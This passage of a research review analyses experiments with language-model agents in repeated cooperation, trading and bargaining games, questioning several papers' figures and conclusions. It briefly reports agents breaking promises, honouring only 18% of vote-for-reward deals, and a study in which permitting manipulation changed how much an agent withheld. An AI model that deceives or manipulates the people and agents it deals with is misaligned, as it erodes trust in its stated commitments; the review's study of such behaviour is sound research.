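These comparisons probably rest on one session each, so chance could account for much of the pattern. Llama 4's persona-based agents also had a cooperation rate of zero in the group of nine, where they could message freely. The evidence for Claude looks stronger, because all three of its theory-informed groups with free messaging used the pool heavily and the restricted group did not. But if the restriction had no effect and one of the four groups failed by chance, the restricted group would be the one that failed a quarter of the time.

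CollabSim also includes discussion in every condition, so it can test only the effect of how much agents may say. The first five rounds of each session come before any discussion, so their cooperation rates would allow a rough comparison within the session, but Chen and colleagues do not publish them.

### Agreeing not to cooperate

Agents can also use discussion to agree on private investment. Chen and colleagues quote the log of a DayTrader session in which this happened. They class it as a failure to balance individual and group incentives, and note that the communication itself worked. They do not report how many sessions ended this way.

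An agreement to stay out of the pool is easier to keep than a promise to contribute, because no agent gains by being the only one to contribute. It therefore needs neither trust nor punishment. People have made such agreements too, including some of Rocco's email groups when they gave up on cooperating.

### Public and private messages

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, August 2026) tests talk among agents more directly. Groups of five agents, all running on the same model, play 20 rounds. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a pool, which grows by 60% before all five share it equally. Each contributed token therefore returns 0.32 tokens to its contributor. The main text gives the number of runs for each set-up as five, but an appendix gives it as between two and five.

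The table shows four conditions without a manager or punishment. Each cell gives the percentage of decisions in which an agent contributed anything, followed by the average contribution in tokens.

| Model | No messages | Private only | Public only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 10.0 | 100% / 16.6 | 100% / 20.0 | 100% / 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% / 9.95 | 100% / 10.0 | 100% / 12.4 | 100% / 10.0 |
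| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 9.7 | 98% / 13.5 | 100% / 15.1 | 100% / 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% / 5.6 | 31.5% / 3.3 | 99.5% / 15.0 | 93% / 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% / 0.4 | 77.5% / 12.2 | 95% / 19.0 | 95% / 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% / 0.0 | 15.5% / 1.2 | 55.5% / 5.3 | 62% / 5.7 |
| Average | 59% / 5.9 | 70% / 9.5 | 92% / 14.5 | 92% / 14.7 |

Average cooperation rose from 59% without messages to 92% with public messages, and adding a private channel made no further difference. Private messages alone raised it only to 70%. Contributions increased more, from about 30% of agents' tokens without messages to over 70% with public messages. Claude's cooperation rate was 100% throughout, but its average contribution doubled.

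Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public messages create norms, while private ones encourage side deals. A simpler explanation is that private messages reach fewer agents. An agent can send one private message a round, to one of its four partners, so a proposal takes much longer to reach everyone.

They also point out that Gemini cooperated less with private messages than with none. This is weak evidence that private talk does harm, because Gemini's cooperation rate without messages differed widely between two sets of runs, at 96% in one and 55.5% in the other. DeepSeek's rates were 64% and 97%. The average over the six models was steadier, at 63% and 59%, so the overall benefit of public talk is much better supported than the result for any one model.

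These results also complicate one of the study's main claims. Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it, but the groups with a manager could also talk, and the comparison groups could not. Talk alone raised Grok's rate to 95%, so the manager can account for little of the increase. Similarly, Qwen cooperated 62% of the time with talk alone, within its 56% to 76% range under a manager.

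### Timing and repetition

To test when players need to talk, Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most against GPT-5.2 and some against another person. People playing the model cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat. One chat before the first round of each game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it only slightly more, to 85%.

Anwar and Georgalos adopted the design of an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, which had found that repeated chat between people brought further gains. Anwar and Georgalos think the model's behaviour explains the difference in results. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games and rarely defected first, so players had little need to restore cooperation in later conversations. People who chatted every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another person than with the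 model.

The no-chat sessions took place at a different university from the sessions in which people chatted with the model. This could explain some of the 35-point gap between them, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

If one early exchange is enough for agents too, DayTrader's schedule may reduce cooperation, because the first discussion comes after round 5. By then, each agent has had five chances to invest privately and see its partners do the same. Chen and colleagues did not test a discussion before round 1, which might help groups that would otherwise begin with mutual suspicion. However, people's agreements in DayTrader weakened between discussions even after a good start.

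Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) studied a different kind of timing in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds without exchanging messages, and each can switch between cooperating and defecting every second. The experimenters delay each agent's move by up to 20 seconds before it takes effect and becomes visible to the other agent. They ran ten trials for each delay with GPT-5-mini and ten with Claude Sonnet 4.

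Mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Nishimoto and colleagues argue that a moderate delay makes defection tempting because retaliation comes late. In one trial, an agent interpreted its partner's slow response as patience and defected. They suggest that longer delays give the two agents less time to get into cycles of exploitation and revenge.

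The recovery could partly reflect the length of the trials, which last only 60 seconds. With a 20-second delay, a defection and the response to it take at least 40 seconds. All the agents also had the same highly agreeable, careless and anxious personality, and Nishimoto and colleagues observed that they often returned to cooperation soon after defecting. Cooperation might not recover among less forgiving agents. For DayTrader, the result suggests that how soon agents can respond to a defection may matter as well as what they say about it.

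Playing more rounds does not always increase cooperation either. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had two GPT-4o agents play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, for either one round or ten. They gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality. Two cooperative agents always cooperated fully in the ten-round games, but pairs with at least one selfish agent generally cooperated less than in a single round.

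The comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because Buscemi and colleagues measured cooperation in the repeated games only in the tenth round, which the agents knew was the last. A pair that cooperated for nine rounds and then defected would count as a failure. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs with a selfish agent cooperated more when they could write to each other in English than when they could not communicate. In a single round, talk reduced cooperation between a cooperative and a selfish agent. Talk may therefore need some future rounds to be useful, although measuring only the last round is a poor way to detect the benefit.

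### Whether anyone can check a promise

Promises matter more when other players can see whether they were kept. In Anwar and Georgalos's two-player game, each player sees the other's move after every round, so both know who defected. Players who said they would cooperate as long as their partner did followed through in 94% to 98% of cases, but players carried out threats to punish a defection only half the time. These figures combine statements by people and by GPT-5.2.

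GPT-5.2 was far less reliable in Shi and colleagues' Diner's Dilemma, where it broke nearly all its commitments. Easier checking may not explain the difference, because the two experiments also differ in the number of players, the prompt and the length of the game. Still, the contrast shows that a model's reliability in one game is a poor guide to its reliability in another.

In the hierarchical groups, ordinary members see only the total in the pool, so they cannot check an individual's promise. Public messages raised contributions anyway. Most of the models largely did what they said, but Qwen broke 33.5% of its promises with public messages and 20.3% with both channels. Seyedin and colleagues counted a promise as broken when the contribution differed from the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or 25%. These rates are approximate because some statements were vague and a language model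 had to estimate the amount they implied.

Agents kept private deals less often. In groups that elected a manager, agents offered one another rewards in exchange for votes, but they fulfilled only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from offer to reward.

Seyedin and colleagues also varied who could see the manager's punishments. When everyone could, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises. When even the punished agent did not learn who had punished it or why, these models broke between 2% and 4.3% of their promises. The researchers conclude that transparency keeps most models honest, but the differences are small and the researchers give no estimate of the variation between runs. The manager could see every contribution in all conditions, so the experiment does not show how much the visibility of contributions matters.

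Instructions can affect how agents use the chance to mislead. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had six agents play eight rounds of a public goods game with private messages, public accusations and optional pledges. Changing one agent's instructions from forbidding manipulation to permitting it affected that agent's contributions about three times as much as changing the reward described in its prompt. Grok 4 withheld none of its tokens under the strictest wording and 96% under the most permissive. However, the score records only what the agent withheld, so it does not distinguish an agent that lied from one that openly refused to contribute.

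### Which features matter most

The evidence is strongest that payoffs affect what talk can achieve. A single word was enough for cooperation in the stag hunt, while Qwen Plus contributed little in a dilemma even when it could send public and private messages every round. A public channel also seems important in groups, since it outperformed a private one on average and for nearly every model. The evidence for an early discussion is weaker because it comes mainly from games people played with a model that was already inclined to cooperate.

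None of these studies directly tested whether promises work better when partners can check them. DayTrader would suit such a test. Researchers could hold the messages and payoffs constant, show some groups each agent's investment after every round, and show the others only the total in the pool.

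## What does trade acceptance show in a trading game?

A trade acceptance rate shows how often agents take up one another's offers. It is a poor measure of how well they trade and a worse one of how cooperative they are. In one of CollabSim's Shape Factory groups, eight agents accepted every offer, but none completed all its orders, and they finished with an average of $174, less than the $200 each started with. Eight GPT-5.5 agents accepted only 31% of offers and finished with an average of $392. Both results have problems, but the same mismatch between acceptance and performance appears elsewhere in the data.

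### The rules and a single trade

CollabSim runs Shape Factory in real time for 15 minutes. Every ten seconds, the program prompts each agent to choose one action: send a message, propose or cancel a trade, answer an offer, make a shape, fill an order or do nothing. Making a shape takes 30 seconds.

Each agent specializes in one shape, which it can make for $15, and two agents share each specialty. Any other shape costs an agent $40 to make, and a completed order pays $60. Agents can trade at any price from $15 to $100. They have a production limit, but Chen and colleagues do not report what it is.

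Suppose a square specialist needs a circle to complete an order that pays $60. It can make the circle for $40 and keep $20, but a circle specialist can make one for $15. If the circle specialist sells the circle for $30, the seller gains $15 and the buyer saves $10. Together they gain $25, the difference between their production costs. Any price between $15 and $40 leaves both better off and only changes how they divide the $25.

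At a price above $40, the buyer would do better to make the circle itself, and above $60 it loses money on the order. If the buyer has reached its production limit, it cannot fill the order without the trade. The trade then creates a gain of $45, and any price up to $60 can suit both sides.

Economists call this kind of benefit a gain from trade. Because of it, Shape Factory is a different test from DayTrader, where a contributor gives up money and depends on the others to do the same. A selfish agent has good reason to buy a circle for $30, and it doesn't have to trust the seller to deliver because the program carries out the exchange. Accepting an offer is therefore consistent with self-interest, and refusing one may just be bargaining. Generosity would be easier to see in the price, for example if a seller took $16 from a buyer who would have paid $39, although that seller may just have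 bargained badly.

### What the measures leave out

Chen and colleagues use three measures of the trading process:

- The trade acceptance rate is the number of accepted offers divided by the number of proposed offers.
- The order fulfilment rate is the share of agents who complete all their orders.
- Messages per trade is the number of messages divided by the number of accepted trades.

The acceptance rate doesn't measure how many offers the agents made, whether the offers were good or who gained from them. The table shows three invented markets, each with six agents with three orders apiece. Every order is for one shape, and every agent completes all its orders, by trading or by making the shapes itself.

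| | Quiet market | Haggling market | Lopsided market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers made | 1 | 60 | 18 |
| Offers accepted | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Order fulfilment rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average final money | $264 | $335 | $335 |
| Share of possible gains from trade | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Poorest and richest agent | $260 and $275 | $335 and $335 | $260 and $410 |

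In the quiet market, the agents make nearly everything themselves and trade once, at $30. In the haggling market, they refuse 42 offers but eventually buy every shape from a specialist at $27.50. The lopsided market is as productive as the haggling market, but three agents always sell at $40 and buy at $15. The other three sell at $15 and buy at $40, and each finishes with $260, the same amount they would have had without trading.

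The fulfilment rate has a different weakness. An agent that fills four of its five orders counts the same as one that fills none. Messages per trade is ambiguous, since a low figure could mean that agents trade efficiently or that they ignore each other's messages. It is also undefined when nobody trades, yet Chen and colleagues report a value of 16 for one group that accepted no offers. That value may be the number of messages the group sent.

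### CollabSim's results

The table gives the acceptance rate, the fulfilment rate and the average final money for each group. The baseline and dashboard groups have six agents.

| Model and agent design | Baseline | Dashboard | 8 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, persona-based | 0% / 0% / $173 | 50% / 0% / $168 | 100% / 0% / $174 | 0% / 0% / $211 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, theory-informed | 0% / 0% / $195 | 67% / 0% / $195 | 50% / 0% / $194 | 0% / 0% / $200 |
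| Qwen3.6-35B, persona-based | 0% / 0% / $173 | 50% / 0% / $168 | 100% / 0% / $174 | 0% / 0% / $211 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, theory-informed | 57% / 0% / $168 | 100% / 17% / $208 | 33% / 0% / $170 | 50% / 0% / $210 |
| GPT-5.5, persona-based | 14% / 33% / $335 | 55% / 50% / $331 | 31% / 38% / $392 | 24% / 10% / $395 |
| GPT-5.5, theory-informed | 18% / 33% / $335 | 86% / 17% / $335 | 32% / 50% / $380 | 29% / 0% / $325 |
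| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, persona-based | 37% / 33% / $285 | 56% / 67% / $335 | 56% / 13% / $346 | 60% / 10% / $332 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, theory-informed | 67% / 33% / $305 | 65% / 17% / $258 | 78% / 0% / $329 | 80% / 0% / $341 |

The persona-based rows for Llama 4 and Qwen3.6 are identical. The two models also match on all three measures in a fifth condition, which limited messages. In four of the five conditions, they have the same number of messages per trade and the same confidence score. Two different models with randomly drawn personas would almost never produce so many matching figures. The most likely explanation is that one model's results appear under both names, but Chen and colleagues do not mention the match. Readers therefore cannot rank the two models as persona-based traders or know which one accepted every offer in the group of eight.

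Some of the averages also conflict with the fulfilment rates. Trades move money between agents without adding any, so a group earns most when specialists make every shape and each order brings in $60 at a cost of $15. Agents in the groups of eight have four orders each, so the highest possible average is $200 plus four times $45, or $380. The persona-based GPT-5.5 group finished $12 above this limit. The theory-informed group matched it, which would require every agent to complete every order, but the published fulfilment rate is 50%.

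The six-agent groups seem to have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues do not state how many orders these agents have, but the pattern in the larger groups suggests three each, which would make the highest possible average $335. Eight of the published averages for six-agent groups, including those with limited messages, are exactly $335, yet their fulfilment rates range from 17% to 67%. These groups may have filled every order, in which case the fulfilment rates are wrong.

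The averages still support a rough comparison. GPT-5.5 and Claude groups averaged between $258 and $395, and Llama 4 and Qwen3.6 groups between $158 and $211. If the production limit allows it, six agents who never trade and make every shape themselves finish with $260 each, which is more than the Llama 4 and Qwen3.6 groups averaged. An average below $200 means that a group spent more on making shapes than it earned from orders.

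The acceptance rates are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not report the number of offers. The persona-based GPT-5.5 agents accepted 13.6% of offers in the baseline and sent 1.33 messages per trade. These figures could describe a session with 22 offers, three trades and four messages, or one with 132 offers, 18 trades and 24 messages. Three trades would mean that the market barely functioned, whereas 18 would be enough to fill all the group's orders with shapes made by specialists, and only the session with 18 trades could produce an average of $335.

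### What the dashboard and larger groups changed

CollabSim's dashboard shows agents one another's money, production, specialty and progress on orders. Trade acceptance was higher with the dashboard in seven of the eight combinations of model and design. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents accept more trades when they can see information about their partners. Agents may also make better offers when they know what others need.

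Average final money rose in two of the eight combinations, stayed the same in two and fell in four. Acceptance also rose while success fell when Claude agents with a dashboard received the page of advice on collaboration. Their acceptance rate was 65%, compared with 56% for the persona-based agents, but their average final money was $258, compared with $335, and 17% of them completed their orders, compared with 67%.

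The dashboard comparison has another problem: Chen and colleagues describe the baseline inconsistently. In their main description of the setup, baseline agents have the dashboard, but the appendix lists the dashboard as a separate condition. Their discussion of the results follows the appendix.

They also conclude that larger groups made more money, probably because agents had more potential trading partners. But the program gives agents in larger groups more orders. If the six-agent groups had three orders each, the highest possible average rises from $335 with six agents to $380 with eight and $425 with ten. Each shape still has only two specialists, so a buyer has no more low-cost suppliers to choose from in a group of ten than in a group of six.

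A fairer comparison uses a scale on which 0% is what agents earn by making everything themselves and 100% is what they earn when specialists make everything. On this scale, persona-based Claude agents achieved 33% of the possible gains from trade in groups of six, 66% in groups of eight and 26% in groups of ten. The gains did not rise steadily with group size, and each figure probably comes from a single session. The extra orders also make the fulfilment rate a stricter test, since an agent in a group of ten has to fill five orders to count as successful.

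In the condition with limited messages, each agent had to wait at least a minute between messages. Messages per trade fell for three of the four models with persona-based agents, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of weaker coordination. But they define the measure as how much communication a successful trade takes, so a fall should indicate greater efficiency. For Claude, messages per trade fell from 7.71 to 4, while average final money rose from $285 to $335 and the fulfilment rate from 33% to 50%.

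Chen and colleagues also describe a ten-agent session in which one agent called the team "active but fragmented". Near the deadline, another stopped trading and made the shapes it needed itself, giving cost as its reason. Chen and colleagues class this as a failure to coordinate around a shared goal. However, the prompt instructs each agent to maximise its own balance while making progress on its orders, and it sets no shared goal.

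An agent that makes a shape for $40 to complete a $60 order earns $20, while waiting for a cheaper one risks earning nothing. The group loses $25 each time an agent makes a shape itself instead of buying it from a specialist, but late in the game making it can be the agent's best choice.

### When people trade with agents

Yao and colleagues had 16 people play Shape Factory, each in a market with five GPT-4o agents. Each person played two sessions in a study of private chat and two in a study of the dashboard. In each study, only half the people had the feature being studied.

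People without chat finished with an average of $406, compared with $366 for people with chat, and the groups without chat completed more trades. Yao and colleagues suggest that chat drew people into long negotiations, while those without it relied on quick offers. They do not report a significance test for the $40 difference, which is only about half a standard deviation and could easily be due to chance with eight people in each condition.

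CollabSim's results fit the idea that traders can trade without much talk. The persona-based GPT-5.5 agents in the group of eight sent only 0.06 messages per trade. An offer to sell a circle for $30 already contains most of what a buyer needs to know. DayTrader has no such offers, so players can propose a joint investment only in words.

People averaged almost the same amount with the dashboard ($375) as without it ($377). Agents averaged $254 with it and $218 without it, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. A group of one person and five agents therefore had a total of about $1,645 with the dashboard and $1,467 without it. The agents bore the whole loss, so a study that measured only the people's results would have missed it.

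People also finished with far more money than the agents, but they may have done so by filling more orders rather than by driving harder bargains. Their final money was more strongly correlated with the number of successful trades (about 0.53) than with the average price (about 0.33). They also improved with practice, earning about $26 more with each successive session. It is unclear whether the agents made a profit, because Yao and colleagues show a starting balance of $200 in one illustration and $300 in another.

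The participants rated the agents as machine-like and incompetent. Across the two studies, the average trust score was 4.60 with chat or the dashboard and 4.31 without. Yao and colleagues describe trust as significantly higher with these features, but they tested each score against the midpoint of the scale, not against the other score. In the chat study, the people who could talk to their partners earned less, so profit in this game is a doubtful measure of trust.

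### When refused offers lead to larger gains

A chip-trading experiment measured players' gains, which an acceptance rate does not measure. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play in groups of three. They then ran the game from the same starting positions with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, programs written specifically for the game.

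Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1. A player who values blue chips at 20 cents can therefore gain by selling them to one who values them at 90 cents. Players take turns proposing trades, three each, and the other two decide at the same time whether to accept. If both accept, the program picks one at random. Players cannot exchange messages.

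Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total gain a group could make without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. The second column of the table shows how much of this gain each kind of player achieved in games with two, three and four colours. The other columns cover the three-colour game.

| Players | Share of possible gain | Proposer's average gain, accepted offers | Proposer's average gain if accepted, refused offers | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted offers |
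|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60%, 59%, 54% | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69%, 62%, 54% | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42%, 42%, 37% | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.4 |
| Bayesian agents | 74%, 80%, 73% | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.9 |

The Bayesian agents gained the most even though other players often refused their offers. Their lead over people was statistically significant with three and four colours but not with two. GPT-4o did about as well as people, with no significant difference in any of the three versions. GPT-4o and Gemini both made cautious offers that other copies of the same model usually accepted, but Gemini's groups achieved much less of the possible gain than people did.

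A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of the values that the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which is the profit multiplied by the chance that someone accepts. An offer that would earn $3 and has a 50% chance of acceptance is worth $1.50 on average, so the agent prefers it to a certain gain of $0.40.

A refusal also gives the proposing agent information. If nobody will give up nine red chips for nine blue ones, the agent can rule out every set of values at which a player would have gained from that trade, and use this to make a better offer later. An agent whose offers are always accepted learns less about how much more it could have asked for.

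Qian and colleagues describe the models' style as concessionary. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o offered nearly two chips for each one it requested in its accepted trades, and it gained about a third as much per trade as people did. This did little harm in a group of identical agents, because each received generous offers from the others. Qian and colleagues warn that a tougher partner could exploit the habit, but they did not test groups that mixed different kinds of player.

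GPT-4o agents also sometimes accepted early trades that gave away chips they would have needed for a better offer later. These early trades would still count as successes in an acceptance rate.

The cautious offers may not have been deliberate concessions. Before people submitted an offer, the screen showed them how much their chips would be worth if someone accepted it. The models had to work this out themselves when they proposed a trade, although the prompt for answering an offer included how much they would gain or lose. In the two-colour game, Gemini's accepted offers cost it about 30 cents each on average, even though its instructions ruled out proposing a trade at a loss. At least some of these offers were probably mistakes that benefited the other player.

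Both models date from May 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how current models bargain. The experiment's method is more useful because it shows that groups with similar total gains can trade in very different ways.

### When an accepted deal achieves little

An accepted deal can also fail to deliver what the parties wanted. In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) simulate six countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of one another's trade over five years, and measure what happens after they agree. The program checks whether it can turn an agreement into valid terms, then limits deliveries to what the exporting country can produce and updates each country's economy.

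The main score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and whether countries meet their import and export targets. The table shows this score alongside the agreement rate for five kinds of agent. The last three use GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Economic score | Trade targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 | 9.2% |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 | 28.4% |
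| Language model with a reasoning prompt | 75% | 57.1 | 43.6% |
| The same, with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 | 54.8% |
| TACTIC, which also learns from the results of past deals | 85% | 68.8 | 71.3% |

Kong and colleagues call the agreement rate a poor proxy for the value of a deal, but their results only partly support this. The five agents rank in the same order by agreement rate and by economic score. However, the agreement rate doesn't show how large the differences between them are. TACTIC's agreement rate was only 10 percentage points higher than that of the language model with just a reasoning prompt, but the share of trade targets it met was 28 percentage points higher.

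Kong and colleagues also describe two ways an agreement can fail. In some negotiations, the countries agreed in general terms on better market access, but the program found no valid policy to carry out. In others, the terms were valid but achieved little, because the exporter could not produce enough or the countries had chosen the wrong product or partner.

The second kind of failure can happen in Shape Factory too. An agent may buy a circle that none of its orders needs, or buy one too late to complete an order. The acceptance rate counts either trade the same as one that earns the buyer $60.

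### What to report alongside acceptance

Researchers who use Shape Factory could report the number of offers and trades, so that readers can distinguish a group that accepted its only offer from one that accepted all 50. Researchers should also report the group's gains as a share of the gains possible, as Qian and colleagues did. For CollabSim, calculating this share requires only the costs, the order payment and the number of orders.

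Each agent's final money would show how the group divided those gains, and the prices would show how each trade contributed to that division. A circle specialist gets nearly all of a trade's $25 gain by selling at $38, but very little of it by selling at $17, when nearly all of it goes to the buyer.

Researchers could also calculate separate acceptance rates for good and bad offers. An agent that can make a circle for $40 should normally refuse to buy one for $55, but refusing lowers CollabSim's acceptance rate. An agent that accepts most offers that would leave it better off and refuses most of the others is trading competently. To test whether it is also generous, researchers would need to look at the prices it proposes when it could charge more.

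## Do the same tendencies appear in other repeated group games?

A model that cooperates in one group game may defect in another, and much of the difference comes from the rules and the prompt. Still, across games, models usually react to their partners' behavior, and they contribute less when the prompt gives them a selfish goal. Findings differ on whether models respond to changes in the payoffs for cooperating.

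### Sanctions and reasoning models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game in which each agent first chooses one of two groups to join. Each group has a pool that grows by 60% before its members share it equally. In one group, members can also pay a token to reward another member with one token or fine them three. The agents cannot exchange messages and appear under new names every round, so they cannot build reputations. The prompt does not give the agents a goal.

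If all seven agents join the same group, a contributor gets back about 0.23 of each token. Four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average and never free-rode, which the paper defines as contributing five tokens or fewer. o1-mini and o1-preview, which are trained to reason at length before answering, free-rode in 69% and 51% of their decisions, respectively.

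The paper concludes that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, but o3-mini's average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. If reasoning itself caused free riding, one would expect contributions to fall. The evidence is thin because o3-mini at the high setting and o1-preview had only one run each, compared with five for the other models.

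The paper adapts an experiment in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama 3.3's 18.7. But people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished. Groups with similar contributions can also earn different amounts. GPT-4o mini agents contributed 14.9 tokens but earned only 41.4 a round, when they would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed. Punishments probably explain this, since each one costs the group four tokens.

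*CoopEval* found a smaller gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models than the earlier study did. In single-round dilemmas, its five newer models nearly always defected, including two that did not use a reasoning mode. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. *CoopEval* instructed agents to maximise their own points, whereas the earlier study left them to infer a goal. The gap in the earlier study may therefore partly reflect differences in the goals that models infer when given none.

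### Changing what cooperation costs

Huynh and colleagues varied how much an agent loses by cooperating in a three-player public goods game. Each agent contributes 10 points or nothing in each of ten rounds, and knows when the game will end. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, so an agent that contributes ends the round 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 points worse off than if it had contributed nothing, whatever the others do.

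A purely selfish agent should contribute nothing in all three versions. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o all contributed more often when the multiplier was higher, in both English and Vietnamese. Cooperation generally began at 40% to 60% and then declined. The averages cover all ten planned runs of each combination for Mistral, but only eight for Claude and six for GPT-4o.

They also gave agents a cooperative or selfish personality. With the selfish personality, Claude contributed about 2% of the time, Mistral about 1% and GPT-4o never. With the cooperative personality, all three contributed more, and GPT-4o contributed much more often in English than in Vietnamese.

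The same models also played a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers multiplied every payoff by 0.1, 1 or 10. This changes the stakes but not which choice gives the higher payoff. GPT-4o defected more when the stakes were small and Mistral when they were large, while Claude showed no clear pattern. By contrast, all three models responded in the same direction to a change in the other game's multiplier.

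### Reaching a shared target

In a collective-risk dilemma, a group must raise enough money to avoid a possible disaster. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raises 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, all six lose their remaining money with a preset probability.

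If every agent contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes and the risk of disaster is p, each agent keeps an average of 40 × (1 − p). The group therefore earns more on average by contributing nothing when p is below 50%, and by raising exactly 120 when p is above 50%.

The researchers tested five models in 3,950 games, ten for each combination of conditions. When all six agents ran on the same model, four of the five (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) contributed about an equal share at every risk from 10% to 100%. Grok 4.20 contributed much more than the target required. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half their games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%.

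Strong risk aversion could explain why a model contributes 20 units even at a 10% risk, but not why every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed when the risk was zero and the money helped nobody.

The original prompt has no stated goal, calls the pool a "climate account" and includes an instruction that the group must reach the target. Replacing this language with neutral wording made little difference to contributions at zero risk. But when the researchers added that only the agent's own final cash mattered, average contributions at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 for Claude and from 20.0 to 1.4 for Gemini. Grok still contributed an average of 36.7 units.

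Even with this goal, most models contributed nearly the same amount whether the risk was small or large. Claude and Gemini contributed about 20 units at both 10% and 90% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little (7.7 units) to contributing an equal share (20.1). When asked separately under the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid better at each risk, but they kept contributing the same amount.

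The models responded more to their partners than to the risk. Huynh and colleagues placed single agents with five scripted players who always contributed 0, 2 or 4. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, while the risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. For an agent that always made the most profitable choice, the risk would have explained half of the variation.

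These responses were often unprofitable. An agent whose partners contribute nothing cannot reach the target alone, so it should keep its money. It may reasonably contribute at first to find out what the others will do. But Qwen and Grok contributed another 12.1 and 11.1 units on average after the target had become impossible to reach.

A group's success also depended on which models were in it. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the group just short. When one Grok agent joined five Qwen agents, it contributed enough extra for the group to succeed in most games.

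### When only the average looks human

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM agents to repeat a large experiment first run with people. Each player occupies a position in a network and chooses one action per round to play against all its neighbours. Two cooperators earn 7 units each. A defector earns 10 from a cooperating neighbour, who gets nothing, and two defectors also get nothing. A player therefore earns 3 units less from each cooperating neighbour by cooperating than by defecting, and nothing from a defecting neighbour either way. The prompt labels the actions green and brown so that models are less likely to recognise the game.

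The researchers tested nine open-weight models on a network of 625 players, each with four neighbours. The models cooperated at very different rates, and the researchers used the closest match to people, a version of Llama 4, for most of their further tests. Its resemblance to the human average is therefore partly due to how they selected it.

Cooperation among the Llama agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. People cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average and the agents in 29.1%. But people differed much more from one another, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points compared with 7 for the agents. The spreads were closer on a second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Even there, a simulation in which everyone cooperated at random with the same probability matched the distribution of human behaviour better than the agents did.

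People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so. Llama's reactions were often stronger, and on the first network, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, the fluctuations in cooperation on these networks looked more like those among people, but the agents' reactions to their neighbours still did not match people's. A DayTrader group could similarly match people's average contributions and still respond quite differently to a defection.

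### Gossip, mediators and contracts

Some rules make cooperation more profitable by letting players learn about one another or make commitments. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how gossip affected eight models, with five runs per condition. One test is a repeated trust game in which an investor sends money to a responder, the amount is tripled, and the responder can return some of it. Players then change partners and roles. In the gossip condition, they can post public messages about how a partner behaved.

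Gossip raised the share of money invested for six of the eight models. The share rose from 0% to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode and from 0% to 32% for o4-mini. The evidence for some of the other increases is weak. For example, Qwen3-235B's share rose from 1% to 15%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points. Kimi-K2 invested nothing in either condition.

The researchers also used a donation game, in which a donor can pay 1 unit to give another agent 5. Nine agents take turns as donor and recipient, and no pair meets twice. A donor who gives may receive 5 in the next round if others reward its good reputation. The prompt includes a discount factor, which is how much a unit in the next round is worth now. A donor can therefore at least break even if the factor is 0.2 or higher, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

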